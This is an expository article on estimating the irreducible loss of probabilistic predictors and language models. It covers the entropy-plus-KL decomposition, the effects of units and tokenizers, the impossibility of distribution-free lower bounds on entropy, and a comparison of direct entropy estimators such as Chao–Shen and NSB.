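# Estimating irreducible loss: how to tell how close a predictor is to optimal

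## Why does a low loss not show that a predictor is close to optimal?

A probabilistic predictor gives a probability to each thing that might happen next. A weather forecaster gives a chance of rain, and a language model, which is a program that continues text, gives a probability to every possible next *token* (a word or a piece of a word). The usual score for such predictions is the log loss, or cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the predictor gave to the actual outcome, averaged over many cases. With natural logarithms, the loss on a single case is 0 if that probability was 1 and 0.693 if it was one half, and it grows without limit as the probability approaches zero.

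Some of this loss is unavoidable. The best forecast for a fair coin gives each side a probability of one half, so no predictor can have an expected loss below 0.693 per flip. The unavoidable part is called the irreducible loss, or the floor, and the rest is the excess loss. Testing a predictor measures only the total.

### The two parts of the loss

Fix one input, such as this morning's weather map. Let p(y) be the true probability of outcome y given that input, and q(y) the predicted one. The expected log loss at this input is the sum over outcomes of p(y) log 1/q(y), and a little algebra splits it in two:

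Σ p(y) log 1/q(y) = Σ p(y) log 1/p(y) + Σ p(y) log p(y)/q(y)

The first sum on the right is the *entropy* of the true distribution. It does not contain q at all, so no choice of predictor can change it. The second is the *KL divergence* from the true distribution to the predicted one, and it is never negative. To see why, note that log t is at most t − 1 for every positive t. Minus the divergence is Σ p log q/p, which therefore cannot exceed Σ (q − p), and that is at most zero. Equality needs q = p. Averaging over inputs X gives the form that Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026) use in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*:

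expected loss = H(Y | X) + average over inputs of KL(true ‖ predicted)

The *conditional entropy* H(Y | X) is the average entropy that remains in the outcome Y once the input X is known. For log loss, this is the floor, and the excess above it is the average KL divergence.

The same quantities measure compression. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) uses Shannon's source coding theorem to explain why log loss is also a code length: a predictor that gives an outcome probability q can be used to encode it with length log 1/q. In a sequence such as text, the input is everything that came before. According to *Scaling limit of the Random Language Model* (2026), an ideal predictor's code length equals the conditional entropy given the last K symbols. As K grows, it approaches the *entropy rate*, the entropy per symbol that remains when the whole past is available.

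Now suppose that rain falls independently from day to day in two places, and that the forecasters have no information about which days will be wet. It rains on half of all days in the first place and on one day in ten in the second. The first forecaster says 50% every day. The second says 30% every day, which is three times the true rate. Their expected losses, in nats (the unit for losses calculated with natural logarithms), are as follows.

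| True chance of rain | Forecast | Loss | Floor | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| 10% | 30% | 0.441 | 0.325 | 0.116 |

The forecaster with the much lower loss is the worse forecaster, so comparing the two on loss alone would rank them in the wrong order. A forecaster who said 50% at both places would have a loss of 0.693 nats at each, but the excess loss would be zero at the first and 0.368 nats at the second.

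*A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (Arora and Goyal, 2023) gives an example from language, a classic sentence in which councilmen refuse demonstrators a permit because "they" feared violence. A human reader is certain who "they" are, so the entropy of the answer is zero. A model that splits its probability evenly between councilmen and demonstrators loses 0.693 nats, all of it excess. The flawless forecaster at the rainy site has the same loss, but none of it is excess.

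Arora and Goyal conclude that nobody can compute the excess from the corpus alone, and that estimating it requires humans. The second claim goes a little far, since a researcher can also build an artificial source with a known floor. The first looks right for natural text, because a long passage usually appears with only one continuation, and the corpus does not show the distribution that continuation came from. The data do provide an upper bound on the floor, namely any predictor's expected loss, because the excess is never negative. Samples alone give no general lower bound, as the next section proves.

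People want to separate the excess from the irreducible loss because they can answer few of their questions from the total alone. A laboratory deciding whether to train further needs to know how much of the remaining loss training could remove. Arora and Goyal argue that a model's mistakes track the excess, and in the scaling law they use (a fitted formula for loss in terms of model size and data), ten times the parameters and data roughly halves the excess while the total barely changes. People choosing training data have a related problem. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of configuration files full of randomly generated keys and hashes, which are hard to predict but teach a model almost nothing. Loss alone doesn't distinguish these files from difficult text that a model could still learn a lot from. Some AI safety arguments, including the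 one for "Scientist AI", also depend on a predictor being near its optimum.

### Why training loss is a worse guide

The decomposition holds only for outcomes that did not influence the predictor, so it does not apply to training loss. If every context in the training set occurs only once, a large enough model can assign probability 1 to the outcome that followed each context. Its training loss is then zero, regardless of the source's entropy.

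Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured memorisation on data whose irreducible loss they knew exactly. They generated sequences of 64 tokens, choosing each token uniformly at random from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each token therefore has exactly 11 bits of entropy, and there is nothing to learn except the sequences themselves. They trained transformers, the neural-network design behind most language models, with between 100,000 and 20 million parameters on these sequences. Models with enough capacity memorised the small datasets completely, so their training loss fell from 11 bits per token to almost zero, even though no predictor can have an expected loss below 11 bits per token on new sequences.

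The models stored about 3.6 bits per parameter. At that rate, a model with 6.86 million parameters can store roughly 25 million bits, enough for about 35,000 of these sequences. If it trained on four million sequences, that capacity could lower the training loss by only about 1%. How far the training loss can fall below the floor therefore depends on the size of the model relative to its data. Arora and Goyal note that developers often use a corpus so large that the model trains on each text only once or a few times, and that the training loss then ends close to the loss on *held-out data*, text from the same source that the model did not train on. Held-out loss is still the one to use, because the decomposition applies to it directly.

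### Units and tokenizers

Natural logarithms give a loss in nats and base-2 logarithms give it in bits. One nat is 1.443 bits, so losses in nats and bits are easy to compare. Comparison is harder when losses are reported per different units of text. Researchers report loss per token, per character or per byte (in plain English text, a byte is one character), and the number of tokens in a text depends on the *tokenizer*, the program that splits the text into tokens.

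Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026), in *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them*, show the problem with models that have learned nothing. A model that spreads its probability evenly over a vocabulary of V tokens has a loss of log V per token, so the smallest vocabulary wins. The standard repair is to divide the total loss by the bytes of the text, which no tokenizer can alter. *Byte Language Models* (2026) gives the conversion, here with 0.693 for the natural logarithm of 2:

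bits per byte = (tokens ÷ bytes) × (nats per token) ÷ 0.693

Suppose one model has a loss of 2.0 nats per token and its tokens average 4.5 bytes, while another has a loss of 2.4 nats per token and its tokens average 6 bytes. The first model's loss is 0.64 bits per byte and the second's is 0.58, so the second predicts the text better despite its higher loss per token.

Bits per byte is not neutral between tokenizers either, although many papers describe it that way. Schaeffer and Koyejo found that on English web text the evenly spread model scores best with a vocabulary of about 24,000 tokens, and that two tokenizers with 200,000 tokens each differed by 0.88 bits per byte before any training. They also prove that, once untrained models under two tokenizers make different predictions, no metric can have all of three attractive properties:

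- only the true distribution scores best;
- equal predictions get equal scores;
- untrained models tie.

Bits per byte has the first two properties but not the tie, which is the right one to give up when measuring distance to the floor. A tokenizer built from real text gives common strings a higher probability before the model has learned anything. The tokenizer and model together therefore start closer to the true distribution, and a measure of excess loss should reflect that. The floor in bits per byte then depends only on the text.

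Bits per byte still measures only text prediction. Schaeffer and Koyejo compared it with task scores for models that others had trained on the same documents with 85 different tokenizers. The correlation ranged from +0.02 on a grammar test to −0.30 on mathematics problems. Lower bits per byte is better, so a useful guide to skill would have shown a strongly negative correlation.

When the floor is uncertain, a model's excess loss is uncertain too, even if its total loss has been measured to three decimal places. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues use a floor of 0.317 nats per byte for recent web text, within a range of 0.260 to 0.334, and they name this uncertainty as the most important limitation of their results. A model with a loss of 0.40 nats per byte on that text could have an excess anywhere from 0.066 to 0.140, a range that spans about a factor of two.

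### Irreducible, given what?

Suppose the forecaster at the site where it rains half the time gets a barometer. It reads low on half the days, and rain follows on 90% of those days and 10% of the others. The irreducible loss falls from 0.693 to 0.325 nats. If the forecaster still says 50% every day, the loss stays the same, but the excess loss rises from zero to 0.368 nats.

Xu and Raginsky (2020), in *Minimum Excess Risk in Bayesian Learning*, prove that extra information never raises the best achievable expected loss, whatever the loss function, because a predictor can always ignore it. This holds on average, but extra information can increase uncertainty in a single case. In an example from *JUCAL* (2026), the listed features of a property make a sale look almost impossible, which leaves little uncertainty. Learning that the property is a Park Avenue penthouse moves the chance of a sale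 towards one half, so the uncertainty goes up.

*Aleatoric* uncertainty remains even when predicting from the true distribution, while *epistemic* uncertainty is the part that more data, capacity or computation could remove. Neither label is permanent, because the loss floor depends on which inputs the prediction problem includes, as the barometer example shows. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) gives an example of two classes that overlap on one measured feature but can be completely separated once a second is added. Adding the feature removes the aleatoric uncertainty, but the epistemic uncertainty tends to grow because a model with more features is harder to fit and needs more data.

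For text, the length of the context is one of those inputs. *Large language models and the entropy of English* (Scheibner, Smith and Bialek, 2025) reports that as models were given more of a web document, the average code length was still falling at around 10,000 characters. The entropy of English is therefore not fully specified unless the context is stated.

*Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (Majumdar, 2026) attributes the loss floor to information that is relevant to the output but missing from the input. Some of this information exists and could be supplied, such as a document that answers a factual question. The rest depends on tastes that have no fixed value, as in creative writing. The distinction helps in deciding what to put into a prompt, but separating the two kinds is a matter of judgement and can't be done by measuring loss.

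The irreducible loss also depends on which outcome is being predicted. Majumdar notes that many different token sequences can satisfy one programming specification. The exact wording of a correct program therefore has positive entropy, even when the specification determines which programs are correct. A model could predict the wording optimally and still have a substantial loss, even if the irreducible loss for predicting correctness on the same task is zero.

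### What "optimal" can mean

So far, the optimum has been the true conditional distribution given the inputs. *DEUP* (2021) calls a predictor that attains this optimum the *Bayes predictor*, which is the standard name. The Bayes predictor's expected log loss at each input is the entropy of the true distribution at that input. Other standards of optimality are easier to meet, and a predictor can meet one of them exactly and still have a large excess loss.

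A predictor can be the best in its model class and still be far from optimal. Hüllermeier and Waegeman distinguish the Bayes predictor, which is optimal, from the best predictor in the chosen class and the predictor that training produces. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues mention a model that ignores context and always gives each token a probability equal to its overall frequency in the language. It is the best of the models that ignore context, and it is *calibrated*, meaning that tokens to which it gives probability p occur a fraction p of the time. But its excess loss over the Bayes predictor equals the mutual information between the context and the next token, which is the most that using the context could lower the loss. Further training within that class cannot reduce this excess.

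Another standard is the best loss achievable with limited computation, which can be far higher than the loss achievable without that limit. Finzi and colleagues define *time-bounded entropy* by searching over programs that run within a fixed time. They pick the program that minimizes the sum of its own length and the expected code length for the data, and that expected code length is the time-bounded entropy. They apply this definition to a pseudorandom generator, an algorithm that stretches a short random seed of k bits into a string of n bits that no fast algorithm can tell from true randomness. (The existence of such generators is a conjecture on which much of cryptography rests.) The string has only k bits of entropy, because the seed determines all of it, but they prove that its time-bounded entropy is nearly n for any predictor limited to polynomial time. If the generator stretches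 256 random bits into a million, the lowest possible loss is about 0.0003 bits per symbol, while the best feasible predictor loses almost 1. That predictor's loss curve would be flat from the start, as it would be on real coin flips.

The last standard is the best prediction from a finite amount of data. Suppose the true distribution belongs to a family with unknown parameters, and a *prior* distribution gives the probability of each parameter setting before any data are seen. The *posterior predictive* then has the lowest expected log loss. It averages the predictions of all the settings, weighted by their probability given the data so far. Xu and Raginsky write its expected loss as the expected loss with known parameters plus the minimum excess risk. For log loss, this excess is the mutual information between the parameters and the next outcome, given the data already seen. In smooth families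 with d parameters, it shrinks roughly as d/(2n) with n observations. Using a language model's parameter count as d would be a mistake. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues point out that the redundant parameters of neural networks break the assumptions behind a related result.

A coin illustrates the size of this term. If every bias from 0 to 1 is equally probable beforehand, the best forecast for the first toss is 50%, with a loss of 0.693 nats. Someone who knew the bias would have an average loss of 0.5, so the ideal Bayesian starts with an excess of 0.193. After a hundred tosses, the excess is about 0.005. Hüllermeier and Waegeman use the same coin to show that 50% is also the right forecast for a coin known to be fair, where the excess is zero. The expected loss on the first toss is 0.693 in both cases.

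## Why can data bound entropy from above but not from below?

Every predictor's expected loss, however bad the predictor, is an upper bound on the floor. Nobody observes an expected loss directly, but the average over fresh data comes close to it. McAllester and Stratos (2020), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, state how close. If the loss on a single case always lies between 0 and some cap F, then with probability at least 1 − δ the average over N independent fresh cases is within this margin of the expected loss:

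F √( ln(2/δ) / 2N )

The cap matters because a predictor that gives some possible outcome a probability of zero has an infinite expected loss, and a finite sample may never include that outcome. For text, anyone can impose a cap by mixing in a small share of a predictor that treats all characters as equally likely. On web pages of 2,000 characters from an alphabet of 100, that predictor loses about 13,300 bits per page, and a model with 1% of it mixed in loses at most about 7 bits more than that on any page. With a million fresh pages and 95% confidence, the margin is about 18 bits per page. If the model averages 1,600 bits, the entropy of a page is at most about 1,618 bits. The developers have to fix the model before they draw the test pages, since memorisation would invalidate the bound.

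If an older model averages 1,800 bits on the same pages, its excess is 200 bits larger than the newer model's, because both losses include the same floor. The newer model's excess is at least zero, so the older model's is at least 200 bits per page, apart from sampling error. This refutes any claim that the older model is near-optimal, without requiring an estimate of the floor. But the newer model's own excess could still be anything from 0 to 1,600 bits. Failing to find a better model doesn't settle the question, because the measured losses would be the same whether no better model exists or nobody has found one yet.

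*One-Sided Inference about Functionals of a Density* (Donoho, 1988) shows that other properties of a distribution also allow only one-sided conclusions. A sample can support the claim that a distribution has at least three peaks, but not that it has at most three, because a fourth might be too small to show up. Entropy would have the same problem if pages could be of any length. A source might draw one page in a trillion from a set so vast that these rare pages account for most of the entropy, yet no realistic sample would include one. The cap F rules this out because a 2,000-character page can add at most 13,300 bits, which is negligible at one page in a trillion.

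### A ceiling on lower bounds

To confirm that the newer model is near-optimal, someone would need a lower bound on the entropy, for example a proof that no predictor can average less than 1,550 bits. McAllester and Stratos prove that samples alone cannot supply one. They consider methods that take N independent samples, count how many distinct items occurred once, twice and so on, and report a lower bound on the entropy. The method has to be *distribution-free*, which means that for every possible source the reported bound exceeds the true entropy with probability at most δ. Then for any source, any N of at least 50 and any k of at least 2:

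reported lower bound ≤ ln(2kN²), with probability at least 1 − δ − 1.01/k

The proof constructs a second source that has low entropy but produces the same kind of sample.

1. Rank the outcomes of the original source from most to least probable. If there are fewer than 2kN² of them, the entropy is below ln(2kN²), because m outcomes can have an entropy of at most ln m. A valid lower bound must then usually be below ln(2kN²) too.
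2. Otherwise, keep the first kN² outcomes unchanged. Replace all the others, the tail, with a block of kN² outcomes that share the tail's total probability equally. The new source has 2kN² outcomes, so its entropy is at most ln(2kN²), however large the original entropy was.
3. No tail outcome has a probability above 1/(kN²) in either source. A sample of N items contains N(N − 1)/2 pairs, so the chance that any tail outcome turns up twice is at most about 1/(2k). This is the calculation behind the birthday problem, which asks how likely it is that two people in a group share a birthday.
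4. When no tail outcome repeats, the counts look the same for both sources: some repeats among the common outcomes, and a number of tail outcomes that occurred once each. The method must usually report at most ln(2kN²) for the second source, so it must do the same for the first.

With 10¹⁰ web pages and k = 100, the ceiling is about 74 bits per page. If each of a page's 2,000 characters carries 0.7 bits, the true entropy is 1,400 bits. Doubling the number of pages raises the ceiling by only 2 bits, so raising it to 1,400 bits would take roughly 10²¹⁰ pages.

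The theorem covers methods that use only the counts, but a variant of the argument applies to methods that also read the pages. Suppose a library holds 10²² pages, each drawn independently from the true distribution of web pages, and a source picks pages from it at random. The entropy of this source is at most 73 bits. Ten billion picks have a 99.5% chance of never landing on the same shelf position twice. If no position repeats, the sample has exactly the same distribution as ten billion draws from the web. So a distribution-free method can't usually report a lower bound above 73 bits for the web, even if it reads every word.

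Only background knowledge about how people write rules out the possibility that web pages come from such a library, because ten billion pages drawn from one would look the same. McAllester and Stratos compare a lower bound on entropy to a proof that no superintelligent model exists, and they are not surprised that such proofs are infeasible.

An estimate can still be accurate without a guarantee. McAllester and Stratos tested several methods on pairs of random vectors whose mutual information they could calculate. In one case, the true value was 106.3 nats. Contrastive predictive coding, which maximises a lower bound that cannot exceed the logarithm of the batch size, gave 4.85 nats with batches of 128, which is ln 128. Their own method gave 104.2 nats. It fits one model that predicts the second vector without the first and another that predicts it from the first, then subtracts the second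 model's loss from the first model's. Each loss is an upper bound on an entropy, so the difference is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the mutual information. On randomly shuffled pairs of news articles, the same method gave −2.4 bits, although mutual information is never negative.

### A related theorem that does not apply to excess loss

McAllester and Stratos also prove that when p is fully known and N samples come from q, no distribution-free, high-confidence lower bound on KL(p ‖ q) can usually exceed ln N. Excess loss is a KL divergence too, but the samples come from p, so this result does not limit what can be proved about a bad model. The proof replaces q with a mixture of q and p in which p has weight 1/N. The divergence from p to this mixture is at most ln N, yet there is at least a one-in-four chance that none of N samples from the mixture come from its p component. *Wasserstein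 Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (Ozair, Lynch and colleagues, 2019) gives a version with samples from both distributions.

For excess loss, the samples come from the true distribution p, and q is the predictor, whose probabilities we can calculate. Lower bounds can then be very large. The even-spread predictor loses 13,300 bits per page and another model loses 1,600, so the first has an excess of at least 11,700 bits, far more than ln N, which is only 33 bits for ten billion pages. An upper bound on the excess is harder to get because it requires a lower bound on the entropy.

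### Contexts that occur only once

The same limit applies to language models, which predict tokens rather than whole pages, because the entropy of a page is the sum of the entropies of its tokens, each given the text before it. If a page has 500 tokens, no method can guarantee that the average entropy per token is above about 0.15 bits, even though the true average in the example is 2.8 bits.

In the library, most of the difference comes from the later part of each page. At 0.7 bits per character, the first hundred characters or so are enough to identify one page among 10²², so a predictor that knew the library would have almost no loss after that. On the real web, almost every context of that length occurs only once, so we see only one continuation. That observation is equally consistent with a source that chose the continuation at random and one that could have produced nothing else.

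*Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?* (Barber, 2020) works out the consequences for yes-or-no outcomes. Suppose a method reports an interval for the probability of "yes" given the input, and the interval must contain the true probability at least 95% of the time for every source. If no input occurs twice, the data can't exclude a source in which every input has a predetermined answer, so that all the true probabilities are 0 or 1. The interval must therefore also contain the actual answer (0 or 1) at least 95% of the time.

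Barber calculates that if the true probability is 50% for every input, these intervals must have an average length of at least 0.95 out of a possible 1. A method that ignores the data and returns the whole range from 0 to 1 95% of the time, and an empty interval otherwise, does as well as any other. If the true probability is always 10%, the average length is at least 0.75. Neither bound depends on the number of samples. The irreducible log loss is 1 bit for the 50% source and 0 for the source with predetermined answers.

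Classifiers that only guess a label also have a floor, the *Bayes error*, which is the lowest rate of wrong guesses that any classifier could achieve. Antos, Devroye and Györfi (1999), in *Lower bounds for Bayes error estimation*, prove that no method of estimating it has a guaranteed rate of convergence. For any method and any sequence of positive numbers that shrinks to zero, there is a source for which the method's average error is at least as large as the sequence at infinitely many sample sizes. The sequence could be 1/ln ln n, for example, which is still 0.32 when the sample size n is ten billion. The inputs in this result are whole numbers, so every input that can occur eventually repeats, and an estimate may well converge for every source. But without further assumptions, no sample size is large enough to guarantee that the estimate is close.

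### When the obstacle is computation

More data would eventually reveal the library, because pages would start to repeat. For the pseudorandom generator from the previous section, which stretches a 256-bit seed into a million bits, the obstacle is computation rather than data. About 280 bits of output usually fit only one seed, so a predictor with unlimited time could try all 2²⁵⁶ seeds, find the right one and predict the rest of the output.

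No feasible predictor can do this. Finzi and colleagues cite a 1982 result by Andrew Yao that no polynomial-time algorithm can distinguish a generator's output from random bits if and only if no such algorithm can predict the next bit noticeably better than chance. Generators of this kind exist only if there are *one-way functions*, which a computer can calculate quickly but no fast algorithm can reverse, except with negligible probability. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, but programmers rely on similar generators every day. For example, the random number generator in JAX, a machine learning library, encrypts the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on with the seed as the key.

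This assumption also limits how high a lower bound on entropy any fast, distribution-free method can report. Suppose such a method usually reported more than 256 bits for truly random million-bit strings. It would have to report at most 256 for the generator's output, which can have no more entropy than that. The method could then be used to tell the two apart, which the assumption rules out for any fast algorithm. Collecting more strings, each from a new seed, would not help.

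Polynomial time allows much more computation than a language model has available. Finzi and colleagues think much smaller differences in computation probably matter in machine learning. One example is the difference between a fixed number of sequential steps and the longer calculation a model can do by writing out its reasoning. If so, the best achievable loss on the same text may depend on how much computation the model can use before it answers.

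That suggests measuring a model against what limited predictors can achieve. One definition of information, called V-information, uses the lowest expected loss within a chosen family V of predictors as the floor. The information that an input carries about an outcome is how much this floor falls when the predictors can use the input. Under this definition, calculation can create information. A decrypted message gives nothing new to an unlimited predictor that has the encrypted text and the key, but it can help a limited predictor a great deal.

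Finzi and colleagues limit the running time instead. Their time-bounded entropy, from the previous section, is the expected code length under the best program that meets the limit. The length of that program, which they call the *epiplexity*, measures the structure that a limited observer can learn. Random bits have high time-bounded entropy and almost no epiplexity, while an alternating string of zeros and ones has little of either. The output of a pseudorandom generator also has almost no epiplexity, which Finzi and colleagues count in favour of the definition, since a limited observer can learn almost nothing from such output.

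The new floor is still hard to find, because nobody can search all the programs that run within a time limit. Finzi and colleagues instead train neural networks of different sizes and look for the shortest total description. This gives another upper bound, which a better architecture or training method might lower.

Data can bound the loss from below for a small family of predictors. In the first example, the margin grows only from 18 to about 39 bits per page if it has to hold for a million fixed predictors at once instead of one. The lowest average loss measured among the million is then within 39 bits per page of the lowest expected loss among them. This bound doesn't apply to models outside the family, which could still do much better.

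### What makes a lower bound possible

All of these results require a method to work for every source. A researcher can get a lower bound by excluding some sources, most simply by limiting the number of possible outcomes. McAllester and Stratos cite earlier work in which a good entropy estimate for a source with M outcomes needs only on the order of M/ln M samples. This is practical for single letters, but there are far too many possible pages for it to work on whole pages.

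For continuous measurements, the usual assumption is smoothness. *Two-Sided Exponential Concentration Bounds for Bayes Error Rate and Shannon Entropy* (Honorio and Jaakkola, 2013) assumes a known limit on how steeply a probability density can rise or fall. With N samples, the method divides the range of a measurement into N^(1/4) bins and counts the samples in each. The steepness limit restricts how much the density can vary inside a bin. Suppose two equally common classes differ in one feature that ranges from 0 to 1, and the steepness limit is 1. With a hundred million samples from each class and 95% confidence, the paper's formula puts the Bayes error within about 1.3 percentage points of the estimate.

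More features make this much harder. Pichler, Piantanida and Koliander (2020), in *On the Estimation of Information Measures of Continuous Distributions*, derive a similar interval for the entropy of continuous data, but it is narrow only when the samples greatly outnumber the bins. Ten bins for each of twenty features make 10²⁰ bins. The interval also requires a known range and a known steepness limit, and if either is missing, no such interval is possible. They point out that nobody can test these assumptions on the samples themselves. Confidence in the interval therefore depends on what the researcher knew or believed before seeing the data.

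Text has no steepness to limit, so people assume limited memory instead. If each character depended only on the five before it, an alphabet of 27 symbols would have about 14 million contexts. Each context would appear 70 times on average in a billion characters, and simple counting would give a good estimate of the entropy. Some direct entropy estimators rely on a version of this limited-memory assumption. It is doubtful for English at any convenient memory length, since Scheibner, Smith and Bialek found that the code length was still falling after around 10,000 characters of context.

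Repeated observations help without any assumption about smoothness or memory. *Distribution-free inference for regression* (Lee and Barber, 2021) studies intervals for the average outcome at a given input when the inputs are spread evenly over M values. With n samples, the shortest possible length is proportional to M^(1/4)/√n, up to a constant maximum. For a million samples, this ratio is 1 when M is 10¹², and the intervals are about as wide as if no input ever repeated. When M is 10⁸, the ratio is 0.1. A million samples still leave 99% of those inputs unseen, but they contain about 5,000 pairs with the same input, which is enough to allow shorter intervals. The intervals start to shorten when M falls below about n², as in the birthday calculation. Knowing exactly how the inputs are distributed does not improve the limit, because the uncertainty is about the outcomes.

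A researcher who builds the source can calculate its entropy instead of estimating it from data. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues knew before drawing any samples that the floor in their memorisation experiment was exactly 11 bits per token, but that figure holds only for the output of the program they wrote.

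## How accurate are direct estimates of entropy?

Direct estimators calculate entropy from how often symbols occur or how soon passages repeat, without training a model. They are appealing for judging a predictor because their estimates do not depend on how good another predictor is. But they have no useful guarantee for text, and their accuracy depends mostly on what they assume about symbols missing from the sample.

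### Plugging in the frequencies

The *plug-in estimate* treats observed frequencies as if they were the true probabilities. Take N independent draws, write p̂ for the fraction of draws that gave a particular symbol, and sum over the symbols:

plug-in estimate = Σ p̂ ln 1/p̂

This comes out too low on average. The observed frequencies are the predictor that fits the sample best, and the plug-in estimate is that predictor's loss on the same sample, so it is a kind of training loss. The true probabilities p usually have a slightly higher loss on the sample, Σ p̂ ln 1/p, and the gap between the two is exactly KL(p̂ ‖ p). The expected loss of the true probabilities is the entropy H. Paninski (2003), in *Estimation of Entropy and Mutual Information*, therefore gets

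expected plug-in estimate = H − expected KL(p̂ ‖ p)

Suppose we estimate the entropy of a fair coin from two tosses. Half the time the tosses match and the estimate is 0. Otherwise it is 0.693 nats, which is the true entropy. The estimate averages 0.347 nats, half the true value.

If every symbol turns up many times, the divergence is close to half of Σ (p̂ − p)²/p. The variance of p̂ is p(1 − p)/N, so each symbol adds (1 − p)/N to the expected sum, and K symbols add (K − 1)/N in total. Halving this gives the first-order bias:

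bias ≈ −(K − 1)/(2N) nats

For 93 different characters and 10,000 draws, the bias is about −0.005 nats, which is negligible. For a million equally likely symbols and 1,000 draws, the formula gives −500 nats, which is impossible because the true entropy is only 13.8 nats. The actual estimate is at most ln 1,000, or 6.9 nats, since 1,000 draws can show at most 1,000 different symbols. *The Harmonic Entropy Estimator* (Mesner, 2025) explains that the approximation fails because the terms it leaves out are divided by powers of each symbol's probability, so they can be huge for rare symbols.

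Repeating the experiment would not reveal the problem, because every set of a thousand draws would contain almost no repeats and so give an estimate close to 6.9. Paninski shows that when the number of symbols grows in proportion to the number of draws, the variance of the plug-in estimate approaches zero but the bias remains. In that case, standard confidence intervals are much too narrow.

Most of the shortfall comes from symbols that never appear in the sample, even when their combined probability is small. Bastos and Montalvão (2025), in *Partitioning the Sample Space for a More Precise Shannon Entropy Estimation*, simulated a source with 1,000 symbols and an entropy of 4.37 nats. Only 141 symbols appeared in 1,000 draws. The other 859 had a combined probability of 4.7%, yet they caused most of the bias. If that 4.7% were spread evenly among them, they would contribute 0.46 nats, about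 a tenth of the total entropy.

### Allowing for symbols that never appeared

The *Miller–Madow* correction adds the first-order bias back, using the number of different symbols in the sample as K. This works when the sample contains nearly all the symbols. Otherwise the correction is too small. The observed K can't exceed N, so the added term stays below half a nat. In the million-symbol example, the correction raises the estimate from 6.9 to 7.4.

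The *Chao–Shen* estimator uses the symbols that appeared exactly once. If f₁ symbols did so in N draws, f₁/N is a good estimate of the chance that the next draw gives something new. This is the Good–Turing estimate of the *missing mass*, the total probability of the unseen symbols. Chao and Shen scale every observed frequency down by 1 − f₁/N, which leaves room for the missing mass. They then divide each symbol's contribution by its chance of appearing in the sample at all, so a symbol with a one-in-three chance of turning up counts three times, for itself and for two like it that did not. With p̃ for the scaled frequency, McCabe and Huang (2026), in *SENECA*, write the result as

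Σ p̃ ln(1/p̃) ÷ (1 − (1 − p̃)^N)

Suppose six draws give one symbol three times, another twice and a third once. The plug-in estimate is 1.01 nats. One of the six draws gave a symbol seen only once, so the correction shrinks each frequency by a sixth, to 0.417, 0.278 and 0.139. At these frequencies, the symbols' chances of appearing at least once in six draws are 96%, 86% and 59%. Dividing each symbol's entropy term by its chance of appearing raises the estimate to 1.26 nats, and most of the increase comes from the rarest symbol.

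The method assumes that the missing symbols have probabilities like those of the rare symbols in the sample. If no symbol appears exactly once, the frequencies stay unscaled. The estimate is undefined if every symbol appears exactly once, because the scaled frequencies are then all zero and the formula becomes 0 divided by 0. A thousand draws from a million equally likely symbols have about a 61% chance of containing no repeat. If exactly one symbol appears twice, the estimate is 13.1 nats, close to the true 13.8. A second symbol appearing twice lowers the estimate by 0.7 nats, to 12.4.

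Coincidences, or pairs of matching draws, also make it possible to estimate entropy with far fewer draws than symbols. If K symbols are equally likely, N draws contain about N²/(2K) matching pairs, so counting the pairs gives an estimate of K, and the entropy is ln K. Ten thousand draws from a million symbols contain about 50 matching pairs, give or take 7, so the entropy estimate is accurate to within roughly 0.14 nats. Hernández, Roman and Nemenman (2022), in *Low probability states, data statistics, and entropy estimation*, credit this idea to the physicist Ma and say that estimation is impossible in a sample with no coincidences.

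The Nemenman–Shafee–Bialek estimator, or *NSB*, extends this idea to unequal probabilities by averaging over possible distributions, which requires a prior. The usual *Dirichlet* priors have a parameter β that acts like β extra sightings of every symbol. *Entropy and Inference, Revisited* showed that choosing β nearly fixes the entropy before any data arrive. With many symbols, the prior standard deviation of the entropy is never more than about 0.61 bits, whereas the entropy of a thousand-symbol source could be anything from 0 to 10 bits. Until the sample is large, the wrong choice of β therefore gives a wrong answer with a narrow error bar.

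Their remedy is to mix all values of β, with weights that make every entropy from 0 to log K about equally probable in advance. The coincidences in the sample then determine which values of β count most. In tests with 1,000 symbols and distributions typical of the prior, 30 draws reduced the error to about 10%.

NSB must be given the number of possible symbols, as *Bayesian Entropy Estimation for Countable Discrete Distributions* (2013) points out, although later versions remove this requirement. It also assumes a certain shape for the tail, the large set of symbols too rare to show up reliably. Hernández and colleagues found that when data are scarce, the estimates from NSB and a close relative are determined by the prior and a few statistics of the sample, namely its size, the plug-in estimate, the number of coincidences and how those coincidences are distributed over the symbols. If two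 sources have very different tails but usually give samples that match on these statistics, the estimate must be wrong for at least one of them.

### Recent comparisons

*To BEE or Not to BEE* (La Torre, Kelly et al., 2025) tested 18 estimators on random distributions with between 256 and 262,144 possible symbols, using 8 to 16,384 draws. It recorded the sample size at which each estimator settled, meaning that its average squared error stopped changing by more than 0.1. Chao–Shen and a refinement called Chao–Wang–Jost, which also uses symbols that appeared exactly twice, settled fastest on large alphabets. With 4,096 symbols, they needed 1,024 draws and the next best group needed 2,048. NSB's entropy estimates did not settle within the range tested. An estimator can settle before it is accurate, so the paper measured accuracy separately. Chao–Shen and Chao–Wang–Jost were also the most accurate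 on large alphabets, but simpler corrections matched or beat them on small ones.

The choice of estimator can change the result a great deal. La Torre and colleagues used several entropies to estimate how much a small program's output reveals about a secret input. From the same 500 runs, the plug-in estimator gave 0.004 nats and the Chao–Shen estimator gave 0.127 nats.

McCabe and Huang compared eight estimators on samples of only ten draws. Their own method, SENECA, replaces the Good–Turing estimate of the missing mass with a self-consistent one, chosen so that a sample drawn from the adjusted probabilities would be expected to miss that same mass. It also needs a rough estimate of the number of symbols. The table gives typical errors in nats for some of these tests.

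| Estimator | Equal probabilities, 2–10 symbols | Equal probabilities, 20–50 symbols | Steeply falling probabilities, 20–50 symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plug-in | 0.33 | 1.39 | 0.81 |
| Chao–Shen | 0.26 | 0.73 | 0.57 |
| Chao–Wang–Jost | 0.25 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
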